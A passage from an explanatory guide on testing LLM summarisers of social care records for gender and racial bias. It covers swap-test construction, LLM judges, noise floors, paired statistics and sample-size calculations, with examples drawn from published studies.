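| Washing | 3 | "cannot wash without help" (3) | 0 | "needs some help with washing" (2) | −1 |
| Going out | 3 | "gets lost when out alone" (3) | 0 | "can find outings difficult" (1) | −2 |
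| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **0** | **1.5** | **−1.5** |

Both summaries are faithful and both mention both needs, but hers makes them sound 1.5 points milder on average.

The source rating cancels out when the woman's summary is compared with the man's. If *S* is the rating of the source, *W* the rating of the woman's summary and *M* the rating of the man's, then (*W* − *S*) − (*M* − *S*) = *W* − *M*. The evaluator still needs *S* to tell whether the model softened her need or exaggerated his. This distinction couldn't be made in Rickman's audit for phrases such as "complex medical history".

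The evaluator should not rate a need that the summary omits. Entering 0 would record the omission of a serious need as a shift of −3 or −4, and a few omissions could outweigh the differences in wording. But excluding omitted needs makes a model that drops the worst problems look better than it is, so the evaluator should report both the average shift and the share of needs omitted.

Averages have two other weaknesses. A need rated 4 can't go any higher, so random rating errors at the top of the scale will look like softening. This should affect both members of a swap pair about equally, which makes the gap between groups more trustworthy than the average shift for either group. The steps on the scale may also differ in importance. Because the English eligibility rules treat needing assistance as being unable, a fall from 2 to 1 may matter more than a fall from 4 to 3. Mrs Hall's rating for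 going out falls below 2 in the summary, and the evaluator could count such falls separately.

Raters should not know the person's gender, or their own assumptions could produce the gap they are supposed to measure. Before rating, a program can replace names with a code, remove "Mr" and "Mrs", and change "he" and "she" to "they". It also has to mask words such as "lady", "widow" and "husband". The evaluator must mask the source in the same way as the summary, because the change of pronoun can itself affect a score, as it did for the classifier of medical training feedback. Masking can't hide style, so a rater who has noticed that sentences beginning "The text describes" are usually about women can still guess the person's gender.

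### Comparing two summaries directly

A clinician or an LLM judge can read both summaries in a pair and choose which person seems to need help more urgently, or answer that there is no difference, instead of rating each summary. This is often easier than choosing a number, and it can detect differences too small to change a rating.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large study of this kind, tested whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently depending on the user's name. For example, when asked for "ECE" projects, it might suggest early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user with a man's name. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the pairs of answers and judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype.

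The researchers first showed the judge which group had received each answer. The judge labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and having the judge match each answer to a stereotype. This is strong evidence for masking, since a judge told to look for gender bias may find it everywhere.

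Eloundou and colleagues also corrected for chance. If ChatGPT gives education and engineering answers equally often to everyone, a quarter of random pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. They therefore subtracted the rate of reversals from the rate of matches, which gives zero in this case. They also showed the judge every pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first.

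Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of care summaries and picks the man as more urgent in 60, the woman in 36 and neither in 104. The net score is (60 − 36) ÷ 200, or 12 percentage points towards men. This score measures how much more often one person seems worse off, but not how much worse off they seem or which summary departed from the record, so it is best used alongside severity ratings.

In the OpenAI study, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats, but above 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. These figures concern chatbot users, not people described in a record, so they are weak evidence about summarisers. But they suggest that an evaluator should report results separately for each type of note, since an overall average can hide a problem in one of them.

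### Letting a model propose the differences

All the instruments so far test for differences the evaluator has already thought of. The word "text" was the largest difference in Gemma's summaries, but nobody would have put it on a list of words about need. In open-ended discovery, a language model reads some of the texts from two groups and proposes how the groups differ. A second step tests each proposal on texts the model hasn't seen.

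*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used GPT-3 to propose differences from a small sample and another model to check them on a larger sample. Its successor, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), also gave the proposing model a goal, to make the proposed differences more relevant.

Eloundou and colleagues adapted the idea to bias. GPT-4o read seven pairs of answers at a time and described possible differences in at most six words each. It then merged the duplicates and judged every pair of answers on each remaining feature. The researchers kept only the features with a statistically significant difference, using a stricter threshold because they were testing many at once. GPT-4o rated the answer to the female name as simpler in language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. With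 100,000 prompts, even a gap this small is statistically significant, but people may not notice it. For one pair, GPT-4o rated one answer as simpler with complete certainty, while human raters slightly favored the other as simpler. The researchers describe this part of their work as a proof of concept.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used a stricter test. They gave one model about 20 pairs of responses from two versions of a language model and had it propose differences between the versions. A separate judge then scored how well each proposed difference fitted new responses, without knowing which version had written them. A proposed difference passed if its scores separated the two versions better than chance, after a correction that limits the share of false discoveries.

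To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly gave one version a personality and tried to recover it. They tested 36 personalities, with four runs each. In every run, at least one proposal named the personality correctly. Nearly all of the groups of prompts produced a description that passed the test, but on average only 65% produced a correct one. A proposal that passes therefore describes a real difference, but may not be the best description of it.

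An evaluator could replace the two model versions with masked summaries about women and about men. The method might find that one set "refers to the document more than the person" without anyone suggesting it. It's less likely to find rare harms, such as one missing diagnosis in 50 summaries, because the proposing model sees only a few pairs at a time. A planted personality is also a much bigger difference than an occasional softened need. The method is most useful for deciding what to measure, and the evaluator can then use the 0 to 4 ratings to check whether the difference affects severity.

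### Checking that the score works

The first check is to score identical text under both genders, as Rickman did with the sentiment tools. Running the check with and without masking shows how much bias the judge has and how much of it masking removes.

The second check is whether the judge agrees with clinicians or social workers, who should rate a sample of needs without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement can vary from one comparison to another. In the OpenAI study, the judge's ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names and 0.48 for which answer used simpler language. Those raters were members of the public, who may not know how serious some care needs are. The evaluator should also check whether the judge's ratings are too high or too low for one group, since a judge can correlate well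 with clinicians overall and still rate women's needs half a point too low.

The judge's instructions need as much attention as the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language models grade reports on computer security, some with planted flaws. With a checklist written by a person, the judges passed nearly all the correct reports. With one written by a model, they passed almost none, mainly because it called for content that the task didn't require. Changing the judge usually changed the pass rate by only a few percentage points. The exception was a general scale from 1 to 5 on which only a 5 counted as a pass. Three judges using it passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. People who know social care should therefore write a description for every point on a severity scale.

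The third check is to plant known softenings. The evaluator takes summaries that match their sources and softens a phrase in half of them, such as changing "cannot wash without help" to "needs some help with washing". The other half get a harmless paraphrase, such as "is unable to wash without help". The evaluator should report the share of softenings that the judge catches and the share of paraphrases that it wrongly flags, because overall accuracy can hide a high rate of false flags. One of Asgari and colleagues' checklists caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones, yet it would be 89% accurate on a test set in which nine reports in ten were flawed.

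An evaluator can also use these two rates to calculate how much of a real gap the judge would miss. Suppose the judge catches 60% of softenings and wrongly flags 5% of unsoftened needs. If a model softens 20% of women's needs and 10% of men's, the judge will flag 0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 16% for women and 0.6 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 10.5% for men. The true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 5.5 points. As long as the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. A judge that catches 30% of softenings and wrongly flags 20% of unsoftened needs would shrink the same gap to 1 point, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the summariser treats women and men alike.

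## How is a name or gender swap test built?

Most of the work in a swap test is making the pairs of records. If rewriting a record also changes a symptom, or the model runs with different settings on the two versions, the summaries' scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the group.

### From résumés to a definition of fairness

The method comes from experiments on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé either a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or an African American-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names got about one callback per 10 sent, and those with African American-sounding names got about one per 15. Because the assignment was random,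 differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

Earlier researchers sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. Résumés avoid both problems. But an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan typically sent each employer four different résumés. A language model can summarise both versions of a record in separate sessions, so an evaluator can compare summaries of the same record with only the name or gender changed.

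Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned a similar idea into a definition for software that makes predictions about people. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(*Ŷ*ₐ(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*ₐ′(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every outcome *y* and every other possible group *a*′. *A* is the person's group, *X* is the other information about them, and *U* is the set of unobserved background factors. *Ŷ*ₐ is the prediction with the group set to *a*, and *Ŷ*ₐ′ is the prediction if the group had been *a*′ and the background factors had stayed the same.

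Under this definition, changing the group can also change *X*. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. The insurer never looks at race, but its prices are unfair because some of these people would have driven a different car and paid less if they had been of another race.

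In a swap test of care records, the evaluator changes only the words that indicate gender. The test is limited to these words because nobody knows what the record would have contained if Mrs Hall had been a man. The social worker might have asked different questions and written a different record.

### Loosening the definition for text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, wrote down this narrower requirement for programs that score text. If *f*(*x*) is the score of a text and *x*′ is the same text with its identity words swapped, they require that

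|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the evaluator will tolerate. One program gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, so it would fail for any sensible ε.

When the model being tested writes summaries, the two in a pair should differ slightly, since one says "she" and the other "he", so the evaluator has to compare their scores rather than require identical text. The model may also write a different summary each time it runs, so scoring only one summary per version of the input can mislead.

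Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, handled both problems by comparing whole distributions of scores. They had a model write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who was a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence with an accountant instead, then scored the sentiment of each continuation from 0 to 1. The baker's continuations were more positive, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions was 0.13. This distance is the difference between the two distributions' shares of scores above a threshold, ignoring its sign, averaged over all thresholds. Their model counts as fair if the distance is below ε.

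This works for any kind of text, but the distance is the same whichever group gets the more positive text. An evaluator looking for understated need has to record the direction of the difference as well as its size.

### Building the pairs

Suppose a record contains the following (the example is invented):

> Mrs Hall, a widow of 84, fell in the bath. Her daughter found her on the floor. She cannot wash without help.

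The swapped version should read:

> Mr Hall, a widower of 84, fell in the bath. His daughter found him on the floor. He cannot wash without help.

The evaluator first chooses source texts, which should resemble the records the summariser will handle, including their length and the ages of the people in them. The evaluator may include extra cases of a rare type so that there are enough to analyse, but the overall average then no longer describes the service's usual mix of cases.

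Next, the evaluator marks every word that indicates the person's group. In the example these are "Mrs", "widow", "Her", "her" and "She". "Daughter" stays as it is because it refers to someone else. Steen and Markert used news articles already annotated to show which person each name or pronoun referred to. They avoided software that makes these links automatically, because it can have gender biases. Care records rarely come with such annotations, so someone has to mark the cues or check a program's output.

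The rewriting can follow fixed rules or use a language model. Rules are predictable because they change only the words the evaluator lists, but they miss any others. A simple search and replace fails even on this short record, because the first "her" must become "his" and the second must become "him". Steen and Markert, whose rules didn't change words such as "chairman", marked up 100 articles by hand to check whether changing these words would affect the results, and found no significant effect. A language model is more likely to handle "widow" correctly, but it may also tidy the prose or make a symptom sound milder. Rickman used a language model for the care records and discarded any pair whose word counts didn't match.

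The evaluator then checks that nothing else has changed. A program can list every word that differs between the versions, but a person should read at least a sample, because a swap can be correct word by word and still produce nonsense. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) made four versions of each passage from fiction to test whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Three people labelled each version, and the researchers discarded all four versions unless the majority answer was the same for each.

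The altered texts may be harder to summarise, which is also worth checking. Steen and Markert had GPT-3.5 rate the relevance of summaries of the original and altered articles. The ratings barely changed for six of their seven models, but the average for the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 3.85 to 3.50.

The evaluator has to leave out some texts because the swap would make them implausible, such as a man's record that mentions his prostate. Others remain plausible, but the answer should depend on the group. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals, and give the example of "That's so gay", which is often an insult, unlike "That's so straight". In health records, the same haemoglobin level can be normal for a woman and low for a man, so a model would be right to describe it differently. The evaluator should report how many texts were excluded and why, because the test doesn't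 cover people with such records.

The model should summarise both versions with the same instruction, length limit and level of randomness, each in a new session. The model version and the company hosting it should also be the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also used the same random seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, for both versions. This can remove some of the chance variation between the two outputs.

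Finally, raters or an LLM judge score the summaries, for example on the 0 to 4 severity scale, without knowing the person's group. Shuffling the summaries helps, because a rater who sees a pair together may guess what the test is about.

### What the test estimates

If *s* is the score and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the two versions of record *i*, the test estimates the mean difference over *n* pairs:

Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*s*(summary of *A*ᵢ) − *s*(summary of *B*ᵢ)]

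In the table below, version *A* is about a woman and version *B* is about a man, so a negative number means the woman's needs sound milder. All three pairs are invented, and the first row uses the average ratings of Mr and Mrs Hall's summaries from the severity example.

| Record | Woman's summary | Man's summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Halls | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Second record | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
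| Third record | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| **Mean** | **2.33** | **2.67** | **−0.33** |

On average, the women's needs sound a third of a point milder. (Three pairs are far too few to show anything about a model.)

Other ways of summarising the same table give different impressions. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose scores differ, is two in three. The woman sounds milder in one pair and the man in another, so counting how often each sounds milder shows no bias. The mean is negative only because the Halls' scores differ by three times as much as those in the third record.

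The mean can also hide bias that runs in opposite directions. If a model plays down women's falls and men's depression by the same amount, Δ will be zero. Xie and colleagues call this bias cancellation, and they found a likely case of it in BERT-large, an older language model. Its accuracy differed by half a percentage point between passages about men and passages about women, which was not significant. But swapping genders changed whether the model was right significantly more often than swapping names within the same gender did. An evaluator should therefore report the flip rate alongside Δ, and compare it with how often the score changes when the gender stays the same.

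### A test on news articles

Steen and Markert built 20 versions of each of 683 news articles for each of two designs. In one, half the people in every article were men and half were women, which shows whether a summariser prefers to mention one gender. In the other, everyone in an article had the same gender, which shows whether the rest of the summary changes. (*HALF* (2025), a later benchmark, reuses the test with just one male and one female version per article.) They applied three main measures to seven models, with 0 meaning no bias:

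| Measure | What it compares | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The odds that the summary mentions a man or a woman from the article | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Invented content | The share of men among people the summary adds, compared with 50% | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Wording and content | Whether summaries resemble those for the same gender more than those for the other | 0.04 to 0.24 |

The low inclusion scores would mean little if the method couldn't detect bias, so Steen and Markert told one model to focus on the women in the text. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. Evaluators of care summaries could run a similar check by telling a model to play down women's needs and seeing whether Δ changes.

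The score of 0.44 for invented content means that about 94% of the added people whose gender the researchers could identify were men. Much of this apparent bias came from the age of the articles. The models often added the name of someone prominent at the time, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, and sometimes restored the real name that the researchers had replaced. A swap can thus conflict with what a model has learned about real events. Private care records should have less of this problem.

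For the third measure, the researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral markers and calculated how similar each summary was to others of the same article. A score of 0.24 means that summaries resembled those for the same gender more closely in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The measure can't show whether a difference is harmful, so the researchers read the summaries that differed most. One model, BART trained on BBC articles, called someone the "first woman" or "first female" to hold a post 23 times, but used "first man" once and "first male" never.

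To use the test on care records, an evaluator would have to measure which facts a summary includes, not which people. Gender also has little room to affect what a news summary includes, because a summariser can do well by favouring the opening sentences. Steen and Markert warn that bias may be greater in more complicated settings.

### A test on emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how five models rated the urgency of emergency patients, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It didn't test summaries, but it is unusually informative about how to build and interpret swapped pairs.

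The researchers took vital signs, complaints, medications and ages from the records of a Boston hospital and made 9,368 short case descriptions. The records contained no names, so the researchers added first names from lists of 20 for each combination of race and gender. In 9,346 cases, they then changed the stated gender and the first name, choosing a new name associated with the same race. For example, a 59-year-old woman called Keisha became a 59-year-old man called DeShawn with the same abdominal pain. They left the other 22 cases unpaired because the complaint was specific to one sex.

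The "net gap" below is calculated from their flip rates and ratios. It is the percentage of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, minus the percentage in which the man did.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed | Flips against women per flip against men | Net gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
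| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat flip rates below 5% as random variation, and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They also measured the noise floor, which is how much the output varies when the text stays the same. They ran 500 descriptions through Gemini twice at its least random setting, and two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) got different levels.

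That noise floor applies only to Gemini, and the table suggests that it is far too low for some of the other models. Once the researchers had removed the name, age and gender, the two texts in a pair should have been identical, so any remaining flips must be noise. If so, the flip rates of DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron are no evidence that gender matters, since they were about as high or higher with those details removed. The comparison is rough, because a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know the patient's age. But Nemotron's 43.8%, which looks like the most alarming figure in the study, could be almost entirely noise.

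The direction of the flips is more informative, because noise should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek's flips split evenly without the identifying details, but when the details were included, flips went against women about twice as often as against men. Gender may have been tipping close decisions. The effect was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against women and 10 against men.

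Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated gender. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, replacing the name with another of the same race and gender gave 1.02, and changing both gave 2.15. This suggests that the stated gender matters more than the name and that changing both has the largest effect.

For Gemini, changing only the gender gave a 19.2% flip rate with no consistent direction, and changing only the name gave 18.5%. Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias arises only from the combination of name and gender. This is doubtful because they ran these extra tests on a different hosting service from the main experiment. Judging by the number of outputs they report, they seem not to have rerun the original descriptions on the new service. If so, every comparison also included the change of service. Removing both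 name and gender gave a similar rate, 18.0%, as one would expect if the change of service caused most of the flips.

### Name, pronoun or stated label?

The choice of cue can reverse a test's conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of indicating a person's group, including names, explicit labels and dialect, across three tasks and three models. For each task and model, it used the direction of bias found with most cues as the reference. Tests with a single cue contradicted that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Tests using names tended to show little difference between Black and white people, while tests using dialect or explicit labels often showed a difference.

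Evidence is mixed on whether names reveal more bias than labels. They might, because developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race or gender, but in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models showed less net bias with names. In their study of pain, Young and Matthews predicted that names would expose a racial bias that labels concealed, but they found no difference between groups with either cue after correcting for the number of comparisons. Their first experiment used only six cases, though, and couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended opioids.

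The smallest cue a test can change is a pronoun. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changes only the patient's pronouns, in about 23,000 medical questions for each of three pronoun settings. This isolates the cue well, but real records usually contain a title, a name and many pronouns, and changing just one of them can make the details inconsistent, such as a man called Keisha. Religion and ethnicity are even harder to change consistently. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) gives the example of a text containing "She", "Christian" and "Church", where changing only one word makes the text contradict itself.

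For a care summariser, the main test should change all the cues together, because they occur together in practice. Changing them one at a time afterwards helps to find which one causes a difference.

### Race and its intersection with gender

A name can signal race, but it may also signal other things, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common among babies of one race than the other, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the birth records but that many people didn't recognise as such. They also checked whether employers might have been reacting to social class, and found little relationship between callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who chose it. They still acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their experiment measured the effect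 of how a name sounds.

Their list wouldn't suit a test of older people's care records. The names came from babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, and an 84-year-old called Lakisha would be unusual. An evaluator needs several names for each group, all common in the right country and generation. With only one name per group, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in the model's output comes from the name itself or from the group it signals. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) avoids names partly for this reason, and signals identity through characteristics associated with each group.

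To study race and gender together, the evaluator can write four versions of each record, such as a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. The extra effect of being both Black and a woman is then:

(Black woman − Black man) − (white woman − white man)

If the average severity scores are 2.0, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.5, this gives −0.5 − (−0.1) = −0.4. The gender gap is 0.4 points larger among Black people, which a test that averaged over race would not show.

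In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews kept each patient's race the same in both versions, so they could compare gender gaps between races but not measure a racial gap. DeepSeek's ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 2.79 for Hispanic patients and 1.92 for Black patients. Age made a bigger difference to Gemini, whose ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over. If the same held for care summaries, an evaluator who tested Gemini only on younger adults' records would miss a bias against older women.

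### Real or synthetic records?

Real records contain the abbreviations, contradictions and vague phrases that a summariser has to deal with, but confidentiality usually prevents an evaluator from sharing them or sending them to an outside company. Synthetic records avoid this problem, and the evaluator can write them so that every swap is plausible. But records written by a language model may contain that model's stereotypes, which is why Steen and Markert decided against generating their articles.

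Some tests mix real and invented material. *EQUITRIAGE* combined real clinical details with invented names, although its short, structured descriptions left out things a nurse would notice, such as whether the patient could walk. Bertrand and Mullainathan started from real résumés and altered the schools and employers. A council could similarly have social workers write records based on real cases, changing the details enough to protect the people involved. It could then run the full test on these records and repeat a smaller version on real ones inside its own systems, to see whether the results agree.

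## How can a group difference be told from chance?

A language model may word its summary of the same note differently on every run, so a difference between one pair of summaries is not enough to show a difference between groups. The evaluator has to show that summaries differ more between groups than they do when nothing about the person has changed.

### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the evaluator summarises each unchanged record several times, using the same settings and scoring as in the swap test. Suppose two summaries of the same text differ by 0.7 points on average on the 0 to 4 severity scale, ignoring which is higher. If the two summaries in a swap pair differ by 0.8 points on average, most of that difference is noise.

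The noise floor depends on the model and the subject. Bellibatlu and colleagues, cited in Young and Matthews's study of pain, gave a clinical AI agent the same prompts repeatedly. The agent changed its decision in 2.2% of repeats about moving a patient to intensive care, but in 17.9% of repeats about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the noise floor for every model they test. *EQUITRIAGE* measured it for only one of its five models.

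Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely next word, reduces the noise but usually doesn't remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

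The cause is rounding. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. The researchers fixed the order of the additions and got 1,000 identical texts, but in a speed test their best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Most councils that buy a summariser couldn't make this change themselves. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills.

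Temperature zero can also distort the gap between groups. Suppose a model writes "cannot wash" in 55% of summaries about men and 45% about women, and a milder phrase in the rest. If the choice depends on a single word, then at temperature zero the model will always write "cannot wash" for men and never for women, which turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. If the rates were 95% and 65%, the model would write "cannot wash" for both groups and the gap would disappear. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, for similar reasons. Evaluators should use the temperature that staff will use, and average over several runs.

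### Comparing the swap with a harmless edit

Rerunning an unchanged text measures only the model's randomness. Swapping the group in a record also changes its wording, and a model may react to any edit, even one that doesn't affect the meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not significant.

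A second experiment, on triage decisions, tested gender swaps and other edits against both baselines. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt, but 12 of those had no larger effect than a paraphrase. An evaluator who had only rerun the prompts would have reported those 12 as effects of the edits, though they were probably just sensitivity to wording.

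A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as many words as the swap does. For one of the triage decisions, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. The paraphrase must also preserve the meaning, which is hard to guarantee in a care record. A paraphrase that softens a symptom raises the baseline and could hide real bias.

This baseline matters most for measures that ignore direction, such as the flip rate. It matters less for Δ, the average difference between the woman's score and the man's. Harmless edits should not consistently make women sound less ill than men, so their effects on Δ should roughly cancel out over many records.

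### Paired analysis and permutation tests

Some people in care records are far more ill than others, and this variation can easily drown out a small gender gap. A paired analysis removes it by subtracting one score from the other within each pair before averaging. If *W* and *M* are the scores of the woman's and man's summaries, the variance of the difference (a measure of how widely it is spread) is:

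Var(*W* − *M*) = Var(*W*) + Var(*M*) − 2Cov(*W*, *M*)

The covariance, Cov, is large when the records that sound serious in the woman's summary also sound serious in the man's. If each variance is 1.5 and the covariance is 1.0, the paired variance is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 1.0. If the evaluator instead compared women's and men's summaries of different records, the variance would be 3.0, and the test would need three times as many summaries for the same precision.

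Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that on a set of 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison of two models needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. A paired comparison that also averages several answers to each question needs only 2 to 4 points.

A permutation test checks whether the average gap could be due to chance. If gender made no difference, the labels "woman" and "man" within each pair would be arbitrary, and swapping them would only reverse the sign of that pair's gap. Thousands of times, a program swaps the labels in a random selection of pairs and recalculates the average gap. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%.

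The three invented records used earlier to calculate Δ had differences of −1.5, 0 and +0.5, which add up to −1. Reversing signs can only produce totals of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all at least as far from zero as −1, so the p-value is 100% and the records provide no evidence of bias. Six records are barely enough. If all six differ in the same direction, the p-value is 2/64, or about 3%, and Young and Matthews point out that a result this weak could not remain significant after correction for the seven patient groups they compared.

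### Several summaries of one record

Repeated summaries of one record, such as Rickman's six summaries of each note, aren't independent evidence. For a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller calculated that treating the questions as independent made the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) about a third of its proper size.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each version of a record before testing. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly averages about two billion data points so that each person or organisation in the audit counts once.

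A mixed model is a regression that handles the repetition directly:

score = overall average + effect of gender + effect of this record + random noise

The term for each record accounts for how ill that person is, so the gender effect comes from comparing versions of the same record. The evaluator should add a second term that lets the gender gap differ from record to record. Without it, the regression counts 50 runs of one unusual record as 50 separate pieces of evidence about gender. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends mixed models partly because they separate differences between test questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

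### Correcting for many tests

An evaluator who tests 20 types of need at the 5% level should expect one significant gap by chance, even if the summariser is perfectly fair. Two common corrections, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and set a separate limit for each. Here are the limits for five invented results:

| Type of need | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
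|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.1% | 1.00% | 1% |
| Washing | 1.2% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Memory | 2.1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| Mood | 4.5% | 2.50% | 4% |
| Eating | 30% | 5.00% | 5% |

Without a correction, the first four gaps are significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the evaluator accepts the last row whose p-value is within its limit and every row above it, which gives three gaps. Under Holm, the evaluator works down from the top and stops at the first row whose p-value exceeds its limit, which gives two. Holm limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore misses fewer real gaps, which makes it a reasonable choice for a first search through many types of need.

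Either correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, enforces this by correcting across all of them, not just those someone chooses to report. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second experiment on pain. Chance alone would produce about 69 p-values below 5%, and none of the comparisons was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

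### How many pairs does a test need?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Miller's formula for comparing two models also works for the two versions of a record:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²/*K* + *σ*²/*K*) ÷ *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *δ* is the true average gap, *ω*² is the true variation in the gap between pairs, *σ*² is the run-to-run noise in one summary's score, and *K* is the number of runs per version. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

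Suppose the true gap on the severity scale is 0.1, as it would be if one need in ten sounded a full step milder for women. Let *ω*² be 0.2 and *σ*² be 0.4. With one run per version, the total variance is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the test needs 7.84 × 1.0 ÷ 0.01 = 784 pairs. With five runs, the variance falls to 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.36, and the test needs about 282 pairs.

| Runs per version | Variance | Pairs needed | Summaries to score |
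|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 470 | 1,880 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 282 | 2,820 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 220 | 4,400 |

Extra runs reduce the number of records needed but create more summaries to score. If suitable records are scarce and an LLM judge does the scoring, five runs are a good choice. If social workers do the scoring, one run on more records is better because it leaves fewer summaries to score. The test needs at least 157 pairs regardless of the number of runs, because repetition can't reduce the true variation between pairs.

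These variances are invented, so an evaluator should estimate the real ones from a pilot with several runs per version. Wang found that in paired comparisons of models, the randomness in the answers is usually larger than the variation between questions. If the same is true of swap pairs, a few extra runs will often be worthwhile.

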